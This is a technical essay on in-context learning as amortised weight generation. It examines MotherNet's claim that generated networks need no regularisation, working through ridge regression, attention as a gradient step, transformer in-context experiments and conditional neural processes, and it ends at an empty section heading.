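# In-context learning as amortised weight generation: what replacing per-dataset gradient descent changes about generalisation and regularisation

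## Two ways to get a trained network from a dataset

Amortised weight generation produces a trained neural network without running a training procedure on the new data. A large network, called the generator or hypernetwork, takes a labelled dataset as input and outputs the weights of a small child network, which makes the predictions. Weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes. The generator needs only one forward pass, a single run from input to output, because its developers have already trained it on many other datasets. The method is called "amortised", a term from accounting, because the large amount of computation used to train the generator once is spread over many later uses.

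The older way is to fit a new network to every dataset. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers have typically viewed weights as the end product of training, and methods that generate them directly are recent. *MotherNet* (Müller, Curino and Ramakrishnan, 2023) presents one such method for small tables of numbers. Müller and colleagues claim that it is fast and also eliminates regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training set.

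### Fitting, overfitting and the usual remedies

Take a table $D$ whose rows are pairs $(x, y)$: some inputs and a label to predict. Choose a small network $f(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and a loss $L$ that measures how wrong a prediction is. Per-dataset training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training rows:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(y, f(x,\theta)\big)$$

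This is empirical risk minimisation. Gradient descent does the search. It computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One pass through the rows is an epoch.

The formula contains no term for rows outside $D$, which can lead to overfitting. *Weight Decay*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a linear model that takes its inputs from two thermometers hanging side by side. Because the two readings nearly agree, weights of 1 and 1 give almost the same output as weights of 501 and −499. But if the tiny difference between the readings happens to correlate with the noise in a few training labels, the second pair of weights scores slightly better on those rows and then fails badly on new ones.

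The same textbook section scales the problem up to 200 inputs and 300 training rows, with a single linear layer as the model. Because the data are synthetic, the benchmarks are known exactly: on new rows, the true weights have an expected loss of 0.5 and a constant guess has 1.5. After 50 epochs the training loss was 0.2 to 0.3, well below the true weights' expected loss, which shows that the model had memorised noise. The loss on held-out validation rows fell to 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three epochs and then rose, typically to between 1.1 and 1.9, so the fitted model often ended no better than the constant guess.

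Weight decay is one of three standard remedies. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so every gradient step also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. In the thermometer case, the sum of squared weights is 2 for the sensible pair and 500,002 for the absurd one, so even a tiny $\lambda$ makes training favour the sensible pair. In the 200-input case, $\lambda = 1/3$ kept the validation loss at roughly 0.75 to 1.05 however long training continued.

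Early stopping halts gradient descent once the validation loss has stopped improving for some number of epochs. In the textbook's experiment, it did about as well as weight decay. Gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and only later the poorly determined ones where noise dominates. Stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ therefore acts much like weight decay with a coefficient of about $1/(\eta t)$.

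Dropout, the third method, sets a fraction of the units in each layer to zero at every training step (Dive into Deep Learning, *Dropout*). The usual explanation is that this stops units from relying on one particular pattern in the previous layer. It is less clear why these methods work in deep networks than the linear case suggests. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, weight decay at typical strengths does not stop a deep network from fitting its training set perfectly, and it may help by matching the patterns in real data better rather than by placing any real limit on the network.

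### Why the strength is hard to choose

Each remedy has a strength that somebody must set: the size of the penalty, the fraction of units, the number of epochs. Such a setting is a hyperparameter. The right value differs between datasets, and for weight decay on a linear model there is a formula for it. If the noise in the labels has standard deviation $\sigma$, the true weights have typical size $\tau$, and there are $n$ rows, then the value that the theory suggests is

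$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

This formula gives a stronger penalty when the labels are noisier and a weaker one when there are more rows. The 1/3 above came from it, with $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $n = 300$. On real data nobody knows $\sigma$ or $\tau$, so practitioners try many penalty strengths and keep the one that gives the lowest loss on validation rows.

Thoroughly tuning regularisation for each dataset can improve accuracy. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) searched for the best mix of 13 regularisers on each of 40 tables, tuning 19 hyperparameters in all with up to four days of computing per table. The tuned network beat the same network without regularisation on 35 tables and lost on the other five by about a percentage point or less. On a heart-rhythm table of 452 rows, tuning raised balanced accuracy (accuracy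 averaged over the classes) from 38.0% to 61.5%. Tuned dropout alone reached only 38.7% there, so the choice of regulariser mattered as much as having one.

But that table left only about 90 rows for validation, on which the search could compare up to 760 settings. With so few rows, luck decides many comparisons. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a 20% hold-out from 120 rows, which leaves 24. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 24 rows has a standard error of about 8 points; on 200 rows it is still nearly 3. (Two settings scored on the same rows share some of that luck, so the error in their difference is usually smaller.)

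A search over many settings tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often this does harm, using the published logs of several large tuning studies. Excluding runs in which tuning had almost nothing to gain, about 60% showed no harm, while in about 10% the final choice was worse on test data than the default or the first setting tried. In a more controlled comparison, going from 500 rows to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of any harm, and the odds were about three times as high for a neural network as for a penalised linear model. The risk is therefore higher for neural networks on small tables, which is also the setting MotherNet targets.

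Cross-validation, which rotates the validation role through different parts of the data, reduces the noise. It made the losses that Schneider and colleagues measured rarer and smaller. But it may not always produce a better model. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that it gave much more reliable performance estimates than a single hold-out on small medical image datasets, but that final test performance was generally similar. Noisy tuning is therefore a real but limited drawback of per-dataset training on small data.

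### Generating the weights instead

The second way replaces the search with a function, a generator $g_\varphi$ with its own weights $\varphi$. It takes the rows of $D$ as input and outputs $g_\varphi(D)$, a complete set of weights for the child network. The input rows are the context, and the rows whose labels the child network predicts are the queries.

To find $\varphi$, developers collect or simulate many datasets and split each into a context $D$ and held-out query rows $Q$, whose labels they know. The generator reads $D$, the child predicts the labels in $Q$, and gradient descent adjusts $\varphi$ to lower the error. This is meta-training. Here are the two objectives together, the first with its weight-decay penalty:

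$$\text{Per-dataset training:}\quad \hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(y, f(x,\theta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

$$\text{Meta-training:}\quad \hat\varphi = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(D,Q)}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} L\big(y, f(x, g_\varphi(D))\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over datasets. Two things have changed between the lines, and it is easy to run them together.

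The optimisation is amortised, meaning it happens once, over $\varphi$, and each new dataset then requires a forward pass. MotherNet took about four weeks to train on one GPU, then 0.14 seconds per dataset on average.

The loss is also now computed on $Q$, whose rows the generator did not read. If the generator outputs weights that fit the noise in $D$, the child does badly on $Q$, where the noise is different, and the gradient moves $\varphi$ away from producing such weights. Any built-in regularisation must come from this held-out loss, not from the generator's speed. If a developer kept the generator but scored the child on $D$ itself, a sufficiently capable generator would learn to output the empirical risk minimiser, so it would produce the child faster but with the same overfitting.

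Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) still runs gradient descent on every new dataset, but it learns the starting weights from many datasets so that the trained network predicts held-out rows well. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning also uses held-out rows, but only to set a few values from one dataset. Meta-training sets all of the generator's weights (89 million for MotherNet) from a huge number of datasets, so chance variation in any one set of query rows averages out.

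The choice of datasets does not average out, and the formula for $\lambda$ shows why this matters. A generator can count the rows in its context and roughly estimate the noise from them. The typical size of the true weights is harder to estimate from a small table, so the generator has to rely on what was typical in meta-training.

In Bayesian terms, the prior is the distribution over possible datasets or functions assumed before seeing any data. For a meta-trained model, it is the distribution of the training datasets. The posterior is the prior after reweighting each function by how probable the context is under it. The posterior predictive distribution is the average of the functions' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Suppose the prior gives two functions equal probability, and the context is three times as probable under the first. Their posterior probabilities are then 3/4 and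 1/4. If the first function gives a query a 90% chance of being positive and the second gives 10%, the posterior predictive probability is 70%.

Minimising squared loss with weight decay is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The strength of the penalty sets the prior's width, which is its only adjustable part. Meta-training instead takes its prior from a collection of datasets, and an ideal meta-trained predictor would match the posterior predictive distribution for that collection.

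### Where the information about the dataset goes

Generating weights is one form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed. The familiar case is a language model picking up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes such prompting, meta-learning and older statistical models all as methods that map the context to parameters and then predict with those parameters.

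Systems that fit that description differ in what they pass from the context to the prediction. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, write every such system as $f(x, g(D))$ and classify it by which of the two functions is learned. Their running example is the motion of an object on different planets, where the laws are the same and only the strength of gravity varies.

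- **Parametric** models learn $g$ and fix the form of $f$. A physicist writes down Newton's equations, and a trained network estimates the gravitational constant from observations. Hypernetworks belong here, with the child's weights in place of the constant. MotherNet is a slightly impure case, since part of each child's weights is learned in meta-training and shared by all children.
- **Explicit** models learn both. One network compresses the observations into a summary vector, and another, which must discover the equations of motion for itself, predicts from the vector and the query. Conditional neural processes, an earlier family of meta-trained models, work this way.
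- **Implicit** models learn only $f$, and $g$ just hands over the data, or a sample of it. A single network takes the observations together with each query and outputs a prediction, with no separate estimate of gravity anywhere. TabPFN, the transformer on which MotherNet builds, is of this type.

As Mittal and colleagues point out, the border is partly a matter of convention, because any computation in $g$ could move into $f$. But not all of $f$'s computation could move into $g$, because $g$ never receives the query. A parametric or explicit model therefore has to select what to keep from the dataset before the query is available. An implicit model can go back to the rows for every query, but this makes its predictions slower.

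### Unfamiliar data, and the claim

A meta-trained model can meet out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike its training data, in three ways.

The dataset may differ in kind from those used in meta-training. Mittal and colleagues meta-trained an implicit model on classification tasks made from images of handwritten digits, then tested it on tasks made from pictures of clothing. With a single pass over the context, its error was 24.9% on new digit tasks and 31.9% on the clothing tasks.

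The dataset may have a different number of variables from those used in meta-training. In another of their experiments, an implicit model had to infer the causal order of a set of variables after meta-training on sets of 20. For linear relationships, the single-pass error was 0.52 with 20 variables and 0.70 with 50.

The query rows may also differ from the context rows, for example when the context holds patients under 50 and the queries are patients over 70. A network fitted by gradient descent has this third problem too, but it doesn't have the first two in the same form because it has no meta-training collection for the data to differ from. Giving up per-dataset training therefore avoids the tuning but adds those two risks.

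In a sentence describing MotherNet's method, Müller and colleagues write that the absence of per-dataset gradient descent "eliminates the need to apply and tune regularization", because the model "was trained directly for generalization". By the two objectives above, that reason is more convincing than the inference from the absence of gradient descent. Training for generalisation means scoring on held-out rows, and dropping gradient descent does not by itself ensure this.

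MotherNet also states, in its discussion of limitations, that the model "learns to regularize according to the datasets presented during meta-training". This claim is weaker, and I think more accurate, because it means that regularisation still happens but is set by the choice of meta-training data. For tables that resemble those data, both claims imply that a generated child network should match or beat a carefully tuned network without any tuning. The claims differ for unfamiliar tables, where regularisation learned from the wrong datasets could be too strong or too weak, and the user has no $\lambda$ to adjust.

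## Linear regression, where the generated weights can be written down

For linear regression, the child network is a single weight vector. If the developer knows how the tasks arise, elementary algebra gives a short formula for the weights an ideal generator would output for any dataset. The formula is ridge regression, or least squares with weight decay, and its penalty is the one a practitioner would otherwise look for by tuning.

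### The best map from datasets to weights

Suppose each dataset has its own true weight vector $w$, whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Each input $x_i$ has the label $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the labels form a vector $y$. The generator takes $X$ and $y$ as input and outputs weights $\hat w$. Its meta-training loss is the squared error on a query row.

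For any context and query, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the label given the context. Because the label is linear in $w$, this means the best weights to output are the posterior mean of $w$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The first term measures how well $w$ fits the context, and the second how plausible $w$ was beforehand. This density is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, which lies where $\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$ is smallest. Setting the gradient of that expression to zero gives

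$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The loss here is a sum over the $n$ rows. For a loss that averages over them, the same penalty corresponds to a weight decay of $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) derives the result for Gaussian weights with any invertible covariance $\Sigma$. The penalty then becomes $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$, so its strength can differ between directions. The function that minimises the meta-training loss includes this penalty even though the loss itself does not.

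With a single input, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Write $S = \sum x_i^2$. The ridge weight is $\sum x_i y_i/(S+\lambda)$, which is the least-squares estimate multiplied by $S/(S+\lambda)$. Its expected squared error, averaged over true weights and noise, is

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat w - w)^2 = \frac{\lambda^2\tau^2 + \sigma^2 S}{(S+\lambda)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from shrinking a true weight, and the second is the error from noise. The derivative of the total error with respect to $\lambda$ has the sign of $\lambda\tau^2 - \sigma^2$, so the error falls until $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ and then rises.

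With $S = 4$ (for instance, four rows with inputs of 1 or −1), $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, least squares has an error of 1.0. The learned penalty, $\lambda = 4$, reduces the error to 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = 16$ the error is 0.68, so a penalty four times too small or too large still removes about a third of the least-squares error.

Meta-training uses only noisy query labels, not $w$ itself. For query inputs with variance 1, the expected query loss is the error of the weight plus $\sigma^2$, or 5.0 for least squares and 4.5 for the best penalty. Detecting a difference this small requires averaging over many datasets.

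### The same map on tasks with larger weights

The same generator does much worse on tasks whose true weights have variance 25, so that a typical weight is 5. It still halves every least-squares estimate, so for a true weight of 5 it outputs about 2.5. Its expected squared error is 6.5, compared with 1.0 for least squares without regularisation and 0.96 for the right penalty for these tasks, $\lambda = 0.16$.

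| Penalty $\lambda$ | Error when $\tau^2 = 1$ | Error when $\tau^2 = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6.50 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 16.04 |

The penalty of 4 reduces error by half a unit on the tasks it was made for and increases it by five and a half units on the others. This is a small case of a general rule. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimal predictor changes when the deployed tasks follow a different distribution from the training tasks.

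More data removes most of the extra error caused by the wrong prior. At $S = 400$ the same generator multiplies the least-squares estimate by 400/404, and its error on the large-weight tasks is 0.0123, against 0.0100 for least squares. Both the harm from a wrong prior and the benefit of a right one are greatest when data are scarce.

A developer who expects both kinds of task can meta-train on both. Let half the datasets have $\tau^2 = 1$ and half $\tau^2 = 25$, with $S = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$ as before. No label tells the generator which kind it has received, but the least-squares estimate is a clue, since it has variance 2 for the first kind and 26 for the second. An estimate of 0.5 is about 3.4 times as probable under the first kind, which therefore has posterior probability 0.77. The first kind calls for a multiplier of 0.5 and the second for 0.96, so the best multiplier is

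$$0.77 \times 0.5 + 0.23 \times 0.96 \approx 0.60$$

An estimate of 8 almost certainly comes from the second kind, so the best multiplier is 0.96. The generator's multipliers are equivalent to penalties of $\lambda \approx 2.6$ for the small estimate and $\lambda \approx 0.16$ for the large one. The penalty now depends on the dataset, as it does when a person tunes it.

A fixed penalty cannot do this. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove that ridge regression is still the best map that is linear in the labels when the weights are not Gaussian. For the mixture, the best penalty is $\lambda = 4/13$, where 13 is the average of the two variances, and the expected error is 0.93. The nonlinear map reduces the error to about 0.84, and an oracle that knew the variance of each task would reach 0.73.

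The mixture also makes failures less severe. On tasks with $\tau^2 = 400$, which neither half of the mixture contains, the generator for $\tau^2 = 1$ would have an error of about 100, while the mixture generator's error would stay below 2.

Transformers can represent this kind of adjustment. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression for a given $\lambda$. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that transformers can also select the penalty by validation error inside the context. Its own construction is a transformer that computes the exact least-squares solution of a simple regression. These results show that suitable weights exist, but whether gradient descent finds them has to be tested by experiment.

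### Attention as weight generation

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between rows. For every row it computes a key, a value and a third vector, usually called a query, which I will call the lookup vector to avoid confusion with query rows. In linear attention, the output for a row is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with that row's lookup vector. Standard transformers first pass the dot products through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one.

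Let the key of each context row be its input $x_i$, let the value be its label $y_i$, and let the lookup vector of a query row be its input $x_q$. With an overall scale $c$, linear attention then outputs

$$c\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q) = \Big(c\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_q$$

The bracket on the right is a weight vector that depends only on the context, so one layer has generated a linear model and applied it to the query.

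One step of gradient descent produces the same vector. At $w = 0$, the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ has gradient $-\frac{1}{n}\sum y_i x_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum y_i x_i$, which matches the layer when $c = \eta/n$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalence and also shows how to start the step from weights other than zero.

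With one input, the layer matches ridge regression if $c = 1/(S+\lambda)$. In the first example above, $c = 1/8$ makes the layer an ideal generator, as long as every dataset has $S = 4$. At $S = 400$, a layer with the same $c$ outputs about 50 times the true weight. If the layer divides by the number of rows, so that $\eta$ stays fixed at 1/2, it outputs half the true weight regardless of the number of rows, whereas ridge regression outputs 99% of it at $S = 400$.

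With several inputs, one gradient step equals ridge regression for every set of labels only if $X^\top X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the inputs vary equally in all directions. Otherwise no single step size matches ridge regression in every direction. Still, one step from zero is an extreme case of early stopping, so even this layer regularises, and meta-training sets how strongly through $c$.

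Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless tasks with 10 inputs and 10 context rows, and compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two gave nearly identical predictions. After a correction for scale, the layer's weights also matched the construction. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way, because the step size suited the training range.

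Deeper linear transformers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven variation. Softmax attention matched less well, since a single head could not equal one gradient step, though two heads came closer. von Oswald and colleagues left noisy labels and weight regularisation to future work, so this experiment shows how a layer can compute weights but does not test whether it learns the ridge penalty.

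With softmax, how much each context row counts depends on the query in a nonlinear way, and in general no single weight vector serves all queries. A weaker statement does hold for ordinary transformers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, study attention followed by a small feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a_0$ be the attention output for a query without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. Define

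$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\|a_0\|^2}$$

Then $(W + \Delta W)a_0 = W a_C$, so a block with the changed weights and no context gives exactly the same output as the unchanged block with the context. The change has rank one (it is a column vector times a row vector), and it is the smallest change that gives the required input to the rest of the network. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to blocks with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step. In a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs given by the formula closely matched the actual outputs.

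This is weight generation in a much weaker sense than MotherNet's. The change depends on $a_0$ and therefore on the query, so there is no child network to save and reuse. The transformer also never computes $\Delta W$. As Dherin and colleagues point out, the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot explain why in-context learning would fit the signal rather than the noise. They also write the successive changes as gradient descent, but note that any sequence of additive updates has that form. They need linear attention with specially chosen weights to recover a true gradient step on the least-squares loss.

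Mittal and colleagues think it is unclear how far the gradient-descent results extend beyond specific set-ups. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about standard transformers trained end to end.

### What trained transformers do with noise

A transformer's predictions are easier to establish than how it computes them. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noiseless linear tasks with 20 inputs. Each of the 32 million training datasets had its own weight vector. The error on unseen tasks was 0.02 after 20 context rows and 0.0006 after 40, where always guessing zero would give an error of 1. Memorising the training vectors cannot explain this result, because even the one closest to a new task's vector would have given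 an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then added noise with variance 1 to the context labels. The best method for such data is ridge regression, but the transformer behaved like least squares, including the spike in error when the number of rows is close to the number of inputs. Its meta-training data had no noise, so the ideal penalty was zero and the model learned no penalty. It overfitted the noisy data even though it was trained to generalise to held-out rows, as the MotherNet argument requires.

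*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) did add noise to the training data, in tasks with 8 inputs. The researchers varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ and searched for the ridge penalty whose predictions came closest to the transformer's. At every setting, the closest penalty was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, as in the derivation. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the learned regularisation comes from the noise and weights in the meta-training tasks.

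The kind of regularisation can change as well as its strength. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on tasks in which only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero. The usual tool for such data is the Lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Although the transformer was not explicitly set up to prefer sparse solutions, its error was 0.58 with 5 context rows and 0.09 with 10, against 0.62 and 0.08 for the Lasso.

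They also made tasks from random two-layer neural networks and compared the transformer with a network of the right architecture, trained by gradient descent on each dataset. After 100 rows, both had an error of 0.17.

Ridge-like behaviour can also come from a model's limited capacity. Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth of their transformers on noiseless tasks, where least squares is ideal. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The smaller models shrank their weights because they lacked the capacity for the exact solution.

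Some evidence also suggests that these transformers compute a weight vector internally. Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read quantities from the hidden states of a transformer trained on tasks with four inputs. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which the ridge formula would need them. Successful probing does not prove that the model uses those quantities, and Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

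### How many tasks meta-training needs

Meta-training can overfit by memorising tasks, much as per-dataset training can memorise rows. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured when this happens. They drew a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors for tasks with 8 input dimensions. Each training dataset used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25, and had up to 16 rows.

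The meta-training prior is then a list of $M$ vectors, and the predictor with the lowest meta-training loss is a weighted average of the list:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

This works very well when the true vector is on the list and poorly when it is not. For new vectors from the same Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$.

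With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the transformer behaved like the weighted average and failed on new tasks. As the list grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training longer on a fixed list gave the clearest sign of a threshold. For lists of about a thousand to 16,384 vectors ($2^{14}$), longer training moved the transformer away from ridge regression and towards the weighted average. At 32,768 vectors ($2^{15}$) and above, longer training moved it closer to ridge regression, and it predicted new tasks about as well as ridge did.

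This is surprising because the weighted average still had a lower meta-training loss. The transformer did well on new tasks by not fully minimising its training objective. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit regularisation in transformers is responsible. To test a simpler explanation, that the transformer merely stores a blurred version of the list, they replaced each vector with a small Gaussian distribution of the best possible width. The transformer still outperformed this blurred average on new tasks.

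The usual questions about regularisation therefore apply to training the transformer itself. In a smaller transformer, for lists below the threshold, the distance to ridge regression first fell during training and then rose, the pattern that leads people to stop training early. Weight decay on the base transformer lowered the threshold but made performance worse. The smaller model's threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ vectors, and more capacity raised it.

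The number of tasks needed is modest, at least for this problem. With the signal-to-noise ratio held fixed, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ vectors for 8, 16 and 32 inputs, so it grew about in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. A developer who simulates a new task for every training step will easily pass such a threshold, but one who relies on a collection of real datasets may not.

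### Tasks and inputs outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same Gaussian as the training list. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of tasks out of training. All their weight vectors had length 1, so each was a point on a sphere in 10 dimensions. They trained transformers on vectors within some angle of a fixed pole and tested them on vectors all the way to the opposite pole.

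Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did equally well everywhere on the sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. The exact Bayesian predictor for the training cap cannot do equally well outside the cap, because its prior gives zero probability to every vector there. The transformers trained on wider caps therefore again beat the ideal predictor for their training tasks, this time on tasks from outside the cap.

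The extrapolation is smaller than the angles suggest, because in 10 dimensions a cap of 120° already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. But Goddard and colleagues argue that high-dimensional geometry doesn't explain the threshold, since it stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75%. The threshold also didn't move when they used 2, 3 or 10 layers.

With few context rows, transformers trained on caps narrower than about 90° beat least squares on tasks from their own cap, because training had already narrowed down the direction of the weight vector. They did poorly on tasks outside their cap, and the transformer trained on the narrowest cap, 15°, was also worse than least squares on its own tasks once the context was long. This is the same trade-off as in the $\tau^2$ example, but for the weight vector's direction instead of its size.

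Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the number of tasks and the width of the cap. Models trained on too few tasks failed even inside the cap, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalised only inside it. Generalising across the whole sphere required both many tasks and a wide cap.

Changes in the inputs cause a different kind of failure. The derivation of ridge regression makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, so an ideal generator would need no adjustment if that distribution changed. Trained transformers, however, are sensitive to such changes. With 40 noiseless rows, least squares has zero error whether the true weights or the inputs are tripled. Garg and colleagues found that the error of their transformer rose from 0.0006 to 0.028 when they tripled the weights, and to 0.58 when they tripled the inputs.

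Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found the same weakness when they shifted the inputs. They trained transformers on 10 inputs with mean 0 and tested them with every mean shifted to 2 or 4. The transformers did moderately worse at 2, and at 4 they no longer learned from the context at all. The prior over weights was still correct in these tests, so the failure came from amortisation error, the gap between the network's predictions and exact Bayesian inference under its training prior. Goddard and colleagues suspect the training inputs were too uniform. When they varied the inputs more during training, generalisation to new inputs improved in a similar though noisier transition.

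## Conditional neural processes

*Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced conditional neural processes (CNPs), which compress the context into one fixed-length vector before making predictions. The transformers in the regression experiments can instead attend to the context rows for every query. Müller and colleagues cite CNPs as a precedent for their claim that training for generalisation removes the need for regularisation, so the successes and failures of CNPs bear directly on that claim.

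### Encode, average, decode

A CNP consists of two ordinary feed-forward networks. The encoder $h$ takes one labelled point at a time and outputs a vector. The model averages these vectors over the $n$ context points, and the decoder $g$ takes the average together with a query input $x_q$:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i), \qquad (\mu_q, \sigma_q^2) = g(x_q, r)$$

The two outputs are the mean and variance of a Gaussian prediction for the query's label. For classification, the decoder outputs class probabilities instead. The order of the context points does not affect $r$. The model computes $r$ only once per dataset, so computation grows with the number of context points plus the number of queries, not with their product.

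Each meta-training step draws a new function, reveals a random number of its points as context, and adjusts both networks by gradient descent to increase the predicted probability of the labels of that function's points.

Garnelo and colleagues first tested the CNP on curves drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel is a formula that sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. If the kernel is known, the exact posterior has a closed form, so the CNP's predictions can be compared with it. With an $r$ of 128 numbers, the CNP's predictions were fairly close to the exact posterior, though less smooth, and improved as the context grew.

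"Conditional Neural Processes" then treated each photograph of a face as a dataset, with pixel positions as inputs and colours as labels. Given 10 random pixels, the CNP completed the image with a mean squared error of 0.039, compared with 0.215 for a nearest-neighbour method and 0.247 for a Gaussian process. The CNP had learned from other photographs what faces look like. With 1,000 pixels the order reversed, and the errors were 0.009 for the CNP, 0.007 for nearest neighbours and 0.001 for the Gaussian process.

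In a third experiment, the model classified handwritten characters with 95.3% accuracy, given one labelled example of each of five classes. Matching networks, an earlier model that compares every query with every example, reached 98.1%.

### The dataset sets the biases

The decoder's first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector $b$. The input is $x_q$ and $r$ placed end to end, so the matrix splits into two blocks:

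$$W_x x_q + W_r r + b = W_x x_q + b(D), \qquad b(D) = b + W_r r$$

Because $r$ is the same for every query, $b(D)$ is a bias vector that depends on the dataset. A CNP is therefore a generator that outputs the first-layer biases of its child network, the decoder. The decoder's other weights are learned in meta-training and shared across datasets. A user could compute $b(D)$, discard the data and the encoder, and keep an ordinary small network. MotherNet's children are reusable in the same way, but its generator also outputs part of the weights in every layer.

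Generated biases can do more than move a curve up or down. Take regression with a single input that is always 1 or −1 in the context, so that the least-squares slope is the average of $x_i y_i$. The encoder $h(x, y) = xy$ makes $r$ equal to this slope. The child then has to multiply $r$ by $x_q$, although $r$ enters only as a bias. Two hidden units that square their inputs are enough:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(x_q + r)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_q - r)^2 = r\,x_q$$

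The biases here are $r$ and $-r$, and all the other weights are constants. However, a decoder with standard activation functions can only approximate the squares, and meta-training fits this approximation only over the range of inputs and slopes in its tasks. The approximation fails far outside that range. A generator that output $r$ as a weight on $x_q$ would not have this problem.

CNAPs, an image classifier that Requeima and colleagues published in 2019, lies between the two designs. It uses a set of labelled images to generate both the final classifier and the parameters that scale features inside a shared network.

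### What the average loses

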